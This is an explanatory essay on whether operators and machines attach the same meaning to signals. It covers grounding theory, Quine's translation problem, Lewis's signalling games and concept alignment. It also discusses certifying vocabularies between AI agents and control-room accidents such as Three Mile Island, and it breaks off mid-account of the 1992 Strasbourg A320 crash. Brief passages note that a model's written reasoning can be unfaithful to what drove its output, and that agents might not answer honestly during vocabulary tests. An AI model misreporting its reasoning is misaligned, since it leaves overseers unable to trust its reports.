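# Shared meaning between people and machines, and whether operators can follow machine reasoning

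## What it means for an operator and a machine to understand each other

An operator here is anyone who directs, supervises or relies on an automated system while it works, from a plant controller at a panel to a developer using a coding agent. Operators work through signals such as typed commands, warning lights, status lines and written explanations. Research on shared meaning examines whether a signal means the same thing to the operator and the machine, and whether the operator can follow what the machine is doing and why. It draws on the psychology of conversation and on decades of work in cockpits and control rooms, and it now also covers language models that write out their reasoning in ordinary English.

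### One instruction, two readings

In an invented example, an operator is inspecting an anchored ship with a small drone. When the drone is level with a cracked weld on the mast, she types "hold here", and the screen shows HOLDING. She means that the drone should stay beside the weld until she has finished looking. The flight software has only one routine for "hold", which fixes latitude, longitude and height, so "here" refers to a point in the air. For a few minutes, the drone stays beside the weld under either meaning. Then the tide turns, the ship swings on its anchor, and the mast moves towards the stationary drone.

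This is a semantic mismatch, in which the same word, number or signal means one thing to the machine and another to the operator. Semantic alignment is the degree to which the two attach the same meaning to the signals they exchange. These terms don't imply that the drone has thoughts, because what "hold" means to the machine is just what the word makes the software do. Philosophers dispute whether that counts as meaning, but the mismatch causes the collision with the mast in either case.

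A better radio link does not ensure that an operator and a machine understand each other. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, H(X|Y) measures how uncertain a receiver remains about a transmitted message X after receiving the signal Y. When H(X|Y) = 0, the receiver can reconstruct the message perfectly. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) points out that two parties can reach that point and still assign different meanings to the message, because Shannon's theory takes the rules for encoding and decoding as known and fixed.

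*The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a less dramatic misunderstanding. A user copies a report to "public", which he thinks is a directory, and then copies a budget there too. He has forgotten to create the directory, so the operating system copies the report to a file named "public" and then overwrites it with the budget. Both commands are legal, and he sees only a fresh prompt. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) gives an example from air defence, where a software agent has to work out whether "the threats on the left" means those on the left of the screen or those to the left of the friendly interceptor.

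### Grounding

People in conversation face the same hazard, and they deal with it by exchanging checks, acknowledgements and corrections to establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding. It adds to the partners' common ground, which is what both know or assume, and know that they share.

That last clause is demanding. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) imagines Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, each must also believe that the other expects it, and so on. Four levels of this come to 30 separate propositions for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and 340 for a group of four, and nobody holds that many in mind. Clark takes a more plausible version from the philosopher David Lewis, in which common ground rests on a shared basis. Ken and Maggy's spoken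 agreement is such a basis because both know it took place, each can tell from it that both know this, and both take it to indicate the same meeting. The operator and the drone have something like a basis in the typed words and the HOLDING light, but it indicates a different place to each of them.

In Clark and Brennan's account, an utterance contributes to a conversation only when the partner accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. After the speaker presents the utterance, the partner may be in one of four states: she has not noticed it (state 0), has noticed it without catching the words (state 1), has heard the words correctly (state 2), or has understood what the speaker meant (state 3). People look for positive evidence of state 3, not just the absence of complaint. They find it in acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a fitting next turn, and unbroken attention. The word HOLDING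 on the drone's screen was evidence of state 2, but the operator took it as evidence of state 3.

According to Clark and Brennan, people in a conversation need to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless. Gossip requires much less precision. Partners also try to minimize the work they do between them, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker will often offer a rough phrase and let the listener help finish it, because that takes less effort overall than composing a flawless one. To save effort, speakers also prefer to correct their own slips, since a correction that the listener starts usually takes extra turns.

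"Hold here" is a rough phrase of this kind. It works well with a human deckhand, who can see the mast and knows that ships swing, but such phrases no longer save effort when the listener is a computer. Brennan notes that most of the work of coordinating then falls on the user, and a user who does not know that a check is necessary will not make one. She proposes that the system show how it has interpreted a command. A prompt such as "Overwrite file: public?" contains two clues that something is wrong, but it does not help a user who answers yes by reflex.

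The effort each step takes depends on the medium. Presenting a message takes less effort in speech than on a keyboard, but a speaker has to produce it quickly because a long pause looks like confusion or withdrawal, while a letter writer can take all day over a sentence. Accepting a message takes almost no effort face to face, where a nod or a well-timed "okay" is enough. On a shared keyboard link the same "okay" may interrupt the other person's typing, and by email silence could indicate any of the four states. Repair also gets harder from face-to-face conversation to keyboard link to email. When replies are delayed, having the other party correct a message takes a great deal of effort, so writers revise before sending instead.

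People adapt how they check understanding to the medium they are using. Clark and Brennan cite a study by Philip Cohen in which tutors told students how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, the tutors first got the student to identify a part ("there's a little plastic blue cap") and gave the instruction only after hearing a yes. At a keyboard, they put the part and the instruction into a single turn. According to Clark and Brennan, this shortcut probably leads to more misunderstandings and makes them harder to repair. Most operators of AI systems now work through text, which has the drawbacks of the keyboard but the advantage that both sides can reread what passed between them, as Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) note in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*.

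Researchers have not settled how far the theory applies to machines. Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and uses "shared context" for other cases. Poelitz and colleagues doubt that mutual belief is a sensible goal for a language model, since a model can repeat a partner's wording without a shared plan. Experiments on such conversations have begun to test this. Clark holds that people treat an artificial agent as a real partner of a non-standard type while knowing that they are pretending. Koschmann criticizes the theory even as an account of human conversation, arguing that Clark's model never adequately explains how subjective meaning emerges step by step. Despite these objections, the theory's useful point for operators probably still holds, which is that someone has to obtain evidence that the machine interprets an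 instruction as intended, whatever the result is called.

### Predicting and directing a partner

An operator cannot check every message, so for the rest she relies on a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves that she uses to predict what it will do. The drone operator pictured a system that stays with whatever it is looking at. Mental models are always partial. *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) quotes the systems theorist Jay Forrester's observation that nobody carries a city in his head, only selected concepts and relationships that represent it. Donald Norman, in an excerpt published by Perlego, adds that people forget details of a system they have not used for a while and confuse similar devices. A good model also has to cover more than normal operation. After a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, ShadowBox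 Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* widened the definition from how a system works to include how it fails and what workarounds exist.

Prediction is also central to the best-known attempt to extend Clark's ideas from conversation to teamwork. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, argue that joint work has four requirements. The partners must agree, usually without saying so, to work together and to repair misunderstandings as they find them. They must also be able to predict each other and to redirect each other when conditions change, and they must maintain their common ground. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that users need to see what automation is doing and will do next, and to be able to redirect it fluently.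 Designers who try to meet the need to see what automation is doing speak of transparency, which means showing the operator its goals, reasons and expected results.

According to the 2004 article, making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable, and an operator who cannot tell how the system will adjust to her may stop adjusting to it. The article also held that no automation existing or in prospect at the time could enter fully into the kind of agreement that people make with each other. Machines have changed enormously since, but operators still need to be able to predict and redirect a partner, however capable it is.

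*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a companion chapter, explains how misunderstandings stay hidden. One partner assumes that the other knows something. The other doesn't know it, or know that he should, so he never asks, and the first partner takes his silence as confirmation. In the chapter's example, a speaker asks an assistant to send a colleague his "presentation", meaning everything he used on the day. She takes the word to mean the slide file, so she doesn't send the handouts for the main exercise. The speaker finds out only because he happens to stop and talk the day before the colleague is due to fly to Vienna.

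Klein and colleagues doubt that reading messages back would have prevented this, because the assistant saw nothing in the request to query. They think the speaker should have explained what the talk was for. This is in slight tension with Brennan's advice to show the interpretation, but the two are compatible because a computer can display its interpretation every time, whether or not anything seems doubtful. That would not have helped with the drone, though, because "Holding position" would have looked fine to the operator too. Telling it "Keep the weld in view while I inspect it" would have served her better, provided that the software could use a stated purpose.

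### Three ways to fail

Suppose the drone's engineers first redefine "Hold here" to mean that the drone should keep its position relative to whatever the camera has in view, and the operator knows this. The next afternoon the drone backs away from the mast, and the screen reads "Moved back: gust of wind". She understands the message, but it is false, and she will wait for the wind to die down when there is none. The drone moved because it lost its visual lock on the weld, and the software shows the same message for every unplanned movement. The message is unfaithful. Faithfulness is whether a stated reason or report matches the process that produced the machine's answer or action.

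So the engineers replace the stock sentence with the controller's own record, thirty numbers that refresh ten times a second. The numbers include the visual tracker's falling confidence, but an operator with a weld to inspect will not find it. The account is now true but illegible. Legibility is how easily and correctly a person can tell, from what a machine shows, what it is doing and why.

Finally, they shorten the record to one clear and truthful line: "Visual lock lost. Holding at safe distance." This immediately brings back a mismatch in meaning, because the software defines a safe distance as two metres from the nearest surface at that moment, while the operator assumes it allows for the mast's swing.

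Each fix left room for another failure, and a test for one failure can easily miss the others. The gust message, for example, would have passed a comprehension quiz with full marks. With language models, the account is often the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace can be easy to read and still be unfaithful. It can also become harder to read through language drift, in which a model's language moves away from ordinary human usage during training. An action log, the automatic record of the steps an AI agent executed, is less likely to be unfaithful because the agent does not write it. But it leaves out the reasons for those steps, and a long log can be as hard to follow as the thirty numbers.

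### Appropriate reliance

Even a faithful and legible account of a machine's reasoning may not change what the operator does. The usual measure of this effect is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, if the drone's software advises that it is safe to stay beside the mast, an operator who relies on it appropriately keeps the drone there if the advice is right and moves it away if the advice is wrong.

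| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate: the inspection goes on | Under-reliance: she breaks off for nothing |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the mast hits the drone | Correct rejection: she moves the drone in time |

A single accuracy figure can hide most of the information in this table. If 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right, an operator who accepts all 100 makes 90 correct decisions but catches none of the errors. A second operator who accepts 85 of the 90 right recommendations and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones also makes 90 correct decisions. Only the second operator is supervising the machine, and only she is likely to notice if its advice gets worse. The rate of correct rejection, or how often operators turn down wrong advice, is therefore worth examining separately wherever researchers report it.

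### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories like those above predict where misunderstandings should arise and what might catch them, but not how often either happens. Accident investigators can establish that a crew under real pressure misread a signal and that this contributed to a disaster, but they seldom learn how many other crews read the same signal correctly. Measurements of models can show that a word works differently inside a system than it does for people, or that the reason a system states is not the one that determined its output. They don't establish whether any operator would have made a mistake as a result.

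To find that out, researchers need experiments with people. If they change only the display, they can show that it caused a change in decisions, though a volunteer's hour-long task differs greatly from a controller's night shift. Records of systems in use show what operators approve, interrupt or ignore on the job. But these records rarely include the right answers needed to score those choices, and operators who pick one way of working may differ from those who pick another.

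## Why the same words can carry different meanings

Until the tide turned, everything the drone operator saw fitted both her meaning of "hold" and the software's equally well. Philosophers of language were debating this problem, most famously with an example about a rabbit, decades before engineers encountered it.

### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as her first guess. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, she tests the guess by working out the speaker's words for yes and no, then pointing to animals and asking "Gavagai?" He says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl. Quine called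 the full pattern of stimulations that lead a speaker to accept or reject a sentence its "stimulus meaning". After enough trials, the linguist can conclude that "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning.

A second linguist suspects that these people talk about parts and not whole things, so he writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Every test that supports her translation also supports his, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts still attached to it. She might try to refute him by pointing to an ear and then a foot, and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. Quine replied that she would first need the local phrase for "is the same as", and her rival can translate that phrase as "belongs with" and keep his theory. Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces Quine's remark that a linguist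 who settles on "rabbit" assumes the speaker is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits". People make much the same assumption about a machine when they read ordinary words on its screen.

Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. This conclusion assumes that only observable behaviour could settle what a word means. Anyone who thinks that events inside a speaker's head also count can accept the story without accepting the conclusion. The assumption is even weaker for machines, since an engineer can read the drone's software to see what "hold" does. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, although they have to interpret what they find.

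Operators have a more ordinary problem than Quine's. The rules "stay beside the weld" and "stay at this point in the air" give a drone the same position while the mast is still and different positions when it moves. There is a fact about which rule the software follows, but the operator hasn't seen a case that reveals it. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Quine's rival translations, such as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts", agree in every possible test, so choosing between them has no practical consequences. Underdetermination requires none of Quine's views about behaviour, only a limited set of observations and two rules that give different results outside it.

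### Two consistent codes that fail together

Quine also doubted that convention could explain meaning, because people would have needed a language in which to agree on the first conventions. Lewis replied in *Convention* (1969) that a convention needs no agreement. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one party had to call back while the other waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to call back, so the original caller did. The opposite rule would have worked almost as well. For Lewis, a regularity in a recurring situation of this kind is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do.

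He treated meaning the same way, using what game theorists call a signalling game. In the basic version that *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* sets out, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal that has no meaning of its own. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both score 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, illustrate the game with Paul Revere's ride in the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and hangs one lantern or two in the belfry. Revere sees the lanterns and decides where to post the militia. The first two columns of scores below are Lepore and Stone's. The last column adds scores for a Revere who ignores the lanterns and always guards the same route, assuming that land and sea attacks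 are equally likely.

| | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere ignores the lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Sexton hangs one for sea, two for land** | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, while Revere reads one as sea and two as land. If the troops come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere sends the militia to the shore. If they come by sea, Revere sees two lanterns and sends the militia inland. Both men follow their codes correctly, but the militia goes to the wrong place every time, so Revere would do better to ignore the lanterns. The failure occurs even though the channel is perfect. In Shannon's terms, H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the route given the lanterns, is zero for anyone who knows the sexton's code.

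Repairing the mismatch also takes coordination, because exactly one of the men has to reverse his code. If both hear of the failure and both reverse their codes, they fail again, just as two Oberlin residents would fail to connect if they both rang back.

A code can also be useful to just one person. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Kate, who often takes her pill in the middle of the night and tips the bottle over so she will know in the morning that she took it. The signal is reliable for Kate, but a visitor would see only a bottle that has fallen over. A status message can likewise begin as an engineer's private shorthand and eventually appear on somebody else's screen.

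Total failure is easy to notice, but in a game with more states, two codes can match in the common cases and differ in the rare ones. If the mast stays still in 98 inspections out of 100, the operator and the drone score 0.98 even though they mean different things by "hold". Lewis's players chose their codes rationally. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, in which the consequences of behaviour reshape the codes. Such feedback would soon correct the sexton and Revere, but it would do little to correct a mismatch that does no harm in 98 cases out of 100.

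Lewis also assumes that the parties to a convention expect things of each other. He wrote that a child who conforms to a language without reason is not a party to its convention. Lepore and Stone make a similar point about honeybees, which coordinate through their waggle dance but may have little alternative to dancing as they do. The drone's flight software is similar. It cannot detect that the operator expects something else, so she or the engineers have to make any adjustment.

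### Shared concepts and shared values

Arguments about AI safety have since used the rabbit example. Most discussion of AI alignment concerns whether a system pursues what people value. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and machines need to share concepts before they can share values. For example, a young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one will believe that the tall glass holds more, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. The child and an adult could both sincerely accept the rule "everyone gets the same amount" and still disagree about whether the two glasses satisfy it.

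Their machine examples include an image classifier that learned to label photographs "wolf" when there was snow in the background. Its makers deliberately trained it on biased pictures, so the example illustrates the argument without showing how often this happens. Anyone who used that classifier to count wolves would get a count of snowy scenes, even if everyone firmly agreed that wolves matter.

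Rane and colleagues set the standard that talking to an AI system should work as well as talking to a person. This does not require identical concepts, since two people can talk about apples even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. Citing Quine, the researchers think fluent language is poor evidence that a system meets this standard. They recommend systems that connect words with sight, touch and other senses and that refine their concepts in conversation.

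There is some tension in using Quine this way, because Rane and colleagues want to look past the words to the conceptual structure behind them, while Quine denied that there is one correct account of what lies there. Their practical standard avoids the dispute, but it brings them back to judging by behaviour. The claim that concepts must come first also seems too strong, since people who disagree about what "democracy" means often work out the concept and the value together. Operators can rely on the weaker claim that agreement on a goal does little good if the words in it refer to different things for the machine than for them.

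### A formal condition for matching concepts

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives a mathematical account of what it takes for a machine's concept to match a person's. In it, a person and a machine observe the same scene. The person describes it with concepts such as colour and shape, and the machine encodes it in internal variables. The two can communicate if she can apply her names for the concepts to those variables without changing what the names mean.

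Imagine that she has a panel with one knob for each of her concepts, and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the colour knob and watches. If a variable responds to that knob and to no other, and moves steadily in one direction, she can safely label it "colour". In the simplest case, where she can change each concept without disturbing the others, Marconato and colleagues require every variable that she is supposed to understand to have the form

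M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

Here M_j is the machine's variable, H_π(j) is the single human concept that it follows, and N_j is random noise. While that concept stays fixed, changes to the other concepts must not affect M_j. As the concept increases, the average value of M_j must either always rise or always fall. Several variables may follow one concept, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings both follow temperature.

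If c is the drone's clearance from the mast in metres, a variable equal to 0.5c meets the condition, because the operator can learn that a value of 2 means four metres. A variable equal to c − 0.3w, where w is wind speed, fails because a drop from 4 to 2.5 could mean that the drone is 1.5 metres closer to the mast or that the wind speed has risen by five units. A variable equal to (c − 5)² depends only on clearance but also fails, because it equals 4 at both three metres and seven metres.

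Checking labels for accuracy is not enough to catch such mixing. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns to encode the shape and size of a white figure, with correct labels for both. It should be impossible to work out the figure's position from its shape and size, but a second program that sees only the model's "shape" and "size" variables can tell better than chance which corner the figure is near. This is concept leakage, which they measure by how much the best possible prediction improves when the predictor can see the concept variables. They prove that variables meeting their condition have no leakage.

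Even when each of a machine's concepts matches a person's, the connections between them can be wrong. A person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. A machine may have one variable that follows temperature and another that follows colour, but no link between them in its model of the metal. It will then predict no change in colour when the temperature rises. An operator who had checked both labels would not have found this error.

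Marconato and colleagues say that aligning concepts is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for understanding. An operator may misread a well-aligned explanation because she is tired or has too much to read. It is often enough to align concepts approximately, or to align only those that appear in messages. The researchers also treat alignment as independent of faithfulness.

The framework assumes that someone can list a particular person's concepts and vary them in a controlled way, but how to collect that information from the person remains an open problem. It also does not rule out the "safe distance" mismatch, in which the software's measure of clearance follows the operator's perfectly, but the software labels distances "safe" from two metres and the operator would do so only from ten.

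### The case for inventing words

A machine may sometimes use a concept that people don't have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some concepts belonging only to people and some only to machines. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, probably used a machine-only concept when it chose its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has fully explained it. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts in the overlap would show differences between people and machines if examined closely.

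They conclude that people and machines each need new words for the other's concepts. Their example of a misleading old word is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests researchers had found the human concept of sentiment. A new label such as "sentiment_M" would remind them that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways they have yet to discover.

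Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to replace any missing word with a long description in existing words, but they consider this impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that a complete map of a network's circuits would serve the same purpose, because a good word leaves out most of the detail. As evidence that people can learn machine concepts, they cite researchers who extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

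To teach a language model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add it to the vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. They have tried this with words for the length and variety of answers. The training data consist of preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers were both longer and more polite, the new word could come to stand for either quality, which is the same ambiguity Quine's linguist faces. A new word has no earlier uses to mislead people, but it still has to get its meaning from examples. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that people and machines have different concepts, so their argument explains what to do about the difference but does not measure it.

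### Certifying a shared vocabulary

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) turns Quine's stimulus meaning into a practical test for AI agents that instruct each other. Suppose a policy agent tells an execution agent to "flag high-risk cases". If the policy agent applies "high-risk" to any concern and the execution agent applies it only to severe ones, the system will miss threats while both agents appear to enforce the same policy.

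The protocol shows both agents the same events and asks whether a term applies to each. An agent may assent, dissent or stay neutral, and a public ledger records every answer so that outsiders can check it. A contradiction occurs when one agent assents and the other dissents. The protocol certifies a term if an upper bound on the true contradiction rate falls below a chosen threshold and both agents take a position often enough. For important decisions, the agents use only certified terms.

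The statistics are easiest to follow when the agents never contradict each other. Suppose they really disagree about a term in 5% of cases. One random test then shows no disagreement with probability 0.95, and 59 independent tests all show none with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If the true disagreement rate were 5% or higher, 59 tests without a disagreement would happen less than one time in twenty. A tester who gets that result can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. With 58 tests the probability is 0.051, slightly too high for that claim. If one test shows a disagreement, the tester needs 93 tests in total to make the same claim.

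Schoenegger and colleagues use the Wilson bound, an approximation that would pass a term after 52 tests without a disagreement. A term that agents actually disagree about in 5% of cases would pass about 7% of the time, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the stated 95%. The guarantee also applies to each term separately. In a vocabulary of 100 terms, each with a 5% disagreement rate, about five would pass even the 59-test version.

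The most important failures can be rare enough for tests to miss. If "hold" goes wrong in one flight out of 200, then 59 random flights will include no failure about 74% of the time. A certificate that the failure rate is below 5% would still be correct, since the actual rate is 0.5%. More seriously, the calculation assumes the tests are a random sample of the situations where the agents will use the word. Engineers who test "hold" 59 times beside a bridge learn nothing about anchored ships, where the disagreement rate could be 100%.

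In simulations with six colour words and a 5% threshold, certification kept disagreement low by shrinking the vocabulary. When two agents' meanings differed moderately, using only certified words cut contradictions from 7.4% to 2.1% but left an average of 2.6 words. When their meanings were random, contradictions fell from 40.7% to 1.8%, but no word was certified in 95% of runs. Even agents with identical meanings kept only 3.8 words on average, because of random noise and limited samples. When one agent's usage drifted after certification, contradictions rose from 2.2% to 4.6% until the protocol retested the words and removed the one that had changed.

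Schoenegger and colleagues also trained two copies of a small language model on different content moderation examples. Two of the six terms, "benign" and "sensitive", passed, and contradictions on 50 new events fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the lower figure represents only a couple of contradictions.

The protocol tests single terms, so "high" and "risk" could both pass while the agents disagree about "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer honestly during the test. Schoenegger and colleagues expect this assumption to need more safeguards as agents become more capable. An operator could take the place of one agent, but she would have to judge at least 59 events for each word, or 2,360 for a 40-word vocabulary, and repeat some of the work after each software update.

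### The case for convergence

This effort might be unnecessary if machines come to share human concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reject this idea, which they call automatic convergence. They argue that models will probably continue to fail on inputs with small changes that mean nothing to people, and that superhuman machines will widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Their argument is not decisive, because the grandmasters in their own example did learn AlphaZero's concepts. There are also theoretical reasons to expect accurate models of the same world to resemble each other.

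In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose that neural networks with different designs and training data are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they took a set of items, found each item's nearest neighbours inside each network, and counted how many the networks had in common. More capable vision models resembled one another more. Language models that predicted text better also resembled vision models more, even though the language models received captions and the vision models pictures. The overlap between language and vision was still small, at about 0.16 out of 1.

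Their explanation is that every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a system that handles many tasks has few left. They show that an idealized learner that predicts which observations occur together learns similarities that depend only on the statistics of the world. The proof assumes that each type of observation captures the underlying events without loss, which pictures and sentences rarely do.

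AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions that guarantee a translation. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and someone tosses it 1,000 times and splits the results into two halves, X₁ and X₂. Once a learner knows the coin's bias, Λ, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂. The learner can also infer the bias almost without error from either half alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

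Now take a second learner that makes the same predictions but explains the connection between the halves with some other variable, Λ′. Each half reveals Λ. If Λ′ left any uncertainty about Λ, the two halves would therefore still have something in common after the learner had taken Λ′ into account. But Λ′ is supposed to explain everything they have in common. In symbols, treating the bias as exactly recoverable from each half,

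H(Λ|Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|Λ′) = 0

where I is the information that the halves still share given Λ′. So the second learner's variable must contain the bias, whatever else it contains. When the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion.

Rabbits plausibly fit this pattern. An ear or a foot is enough to identify the species, and the species explains much of what the ear and foot have in common, so people and machines may both learn the category "rabbit". The theorem assumes that the learners make the same predictions and that the world contains a variable of this kind. "Safe", "urgent" and "high-risk" may not refer to such a variable, because their boundaries depend on what people want to avoid.

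Unlike the drone's flight software, language models learn words from a vast record of people using them. In Lewis's theory, people extend a convention to new cases by following precedent, and this record is full of precedents. That is probably the best reason to expect models to use common words much as people do. The record is less useful for a word that has a special meaning on one ship or in one company, and further training can move a model away from the usage it learned.

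Two parties can have exactly the same concepts and still disagree about what a word means. The sexton and Revere have the same concepts of land and sea, and anyone who knows one man's code can work out the other's by reversing it. They would get full marks on a test of shared information, yet they score 0 for agreement. Comparing nearest neighbours inside two networks has the same limitation, because it ignores which words the networks attach to the items. Two moderation systems could give every post the same risk score, but if one applies "high-risk" above 0.3 and the other above 0.7, they will contradict each other about every post in between. Suppose the engineers connect the drone to a language model that correctly predicts that anchored ships swing. If the model passes "hold" to the old flight routine, the mast will still hit the drone.

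Convergence would make such mismatches easier to repair, however. Marconato and colleagues consider a person with ℓ yes-or-no concepts. If the machine's variables mix those concepts together, finding the right translation might take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples. If each variable already follows one concept, a person can find the translation by changing each concept once and seeing which variable changes. For 20 concepts, someone would still have to carry out 20 checks, but might otherwise need up to about a million labelled examples.

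## Accidents in which operators misread a machine's signals

In the drone example, HOLDING showed that the software had accepted a command, but the operator took it to mean that the drone would stay in place. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread a control-room light in a similar way in 1979, and their mistake contributed to the partial meltdown of a reactor.

### A light that followed the command

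Three Mile Island's second reactor was running at close to full power in the early hours of 28 March when a pump supplying cooling water stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure fell again, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. According to the President's Commission on the accident, the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

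For more than two hours, water that should have covered the reactor's fuel escaped through the valve. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, reports that the instruments also indicated that too much water was entering the reactor vessel, so the operators did not replace what was escaping. The President's Commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. Nobody died, but Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, puts the cost at $973 million.

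"The system has sent a close command" and "the valve is closed" are both true whenever the valve works. An operator could watch the light throughout normal operation without finding out which one it indicated, just as the drone operator could while the mast stayed still. The two readings differed only when the valve failed, which was when the operators most needed to know its position.

The operators had other evidence, including what BTW Media lists as unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But they had to pick out and combine these signs while more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and they couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so a lit alarm can't have stood out much. The panel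 showed the coolant's temperature and pressure, but it didn't directly show that the combination meant the water was turning into steam.

The operators also missed a signal that they would have understood. Fourteen seconds into the accident, one of them noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. These pumps should have supplied water to the steam generators to remove heat, but closed valves blocked both lines. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. According to the investigation, as quoted in Physics Today, a yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the operators found and opened the valves. Clearer labels on the lights would have made no difference, because the operators already knew what the lights meant.

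Other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause of the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission accepted that the operators' actions turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also asked why they had acted that way. Their training had left even senior operators unprepared for an accident this confusing, and the written procedures could be read as recommending what they did. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had described a similar accident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not.

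How much the light mattered is very uncertain, even though there is no doubt about what it indicated. The crew held several false beliefs, and a light that showed the valve's actual position would have corrected only one of them.

### One number, two descents

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The main source is the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

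A320 pilots could set the autopilot's descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode they set an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode they set a rate in hundreds of feet per minute. One knob set both values, and one small window displayed them. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The window also named the active mode, but in letters a third the size of the digits. The button for changing modes was some distance away, in the middle of the panel.

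The captain and the controller had already misunderstood each other. The captain was planning one approach and the controller was expecting another, and neither realized this until the controller warned of a delay. The captain then changed his plan, and the controller offered radar guidance to save time. While preparing for the new approach, the captain correctly converted the published slope of 5.5% into an angle of 3.3 degrees.

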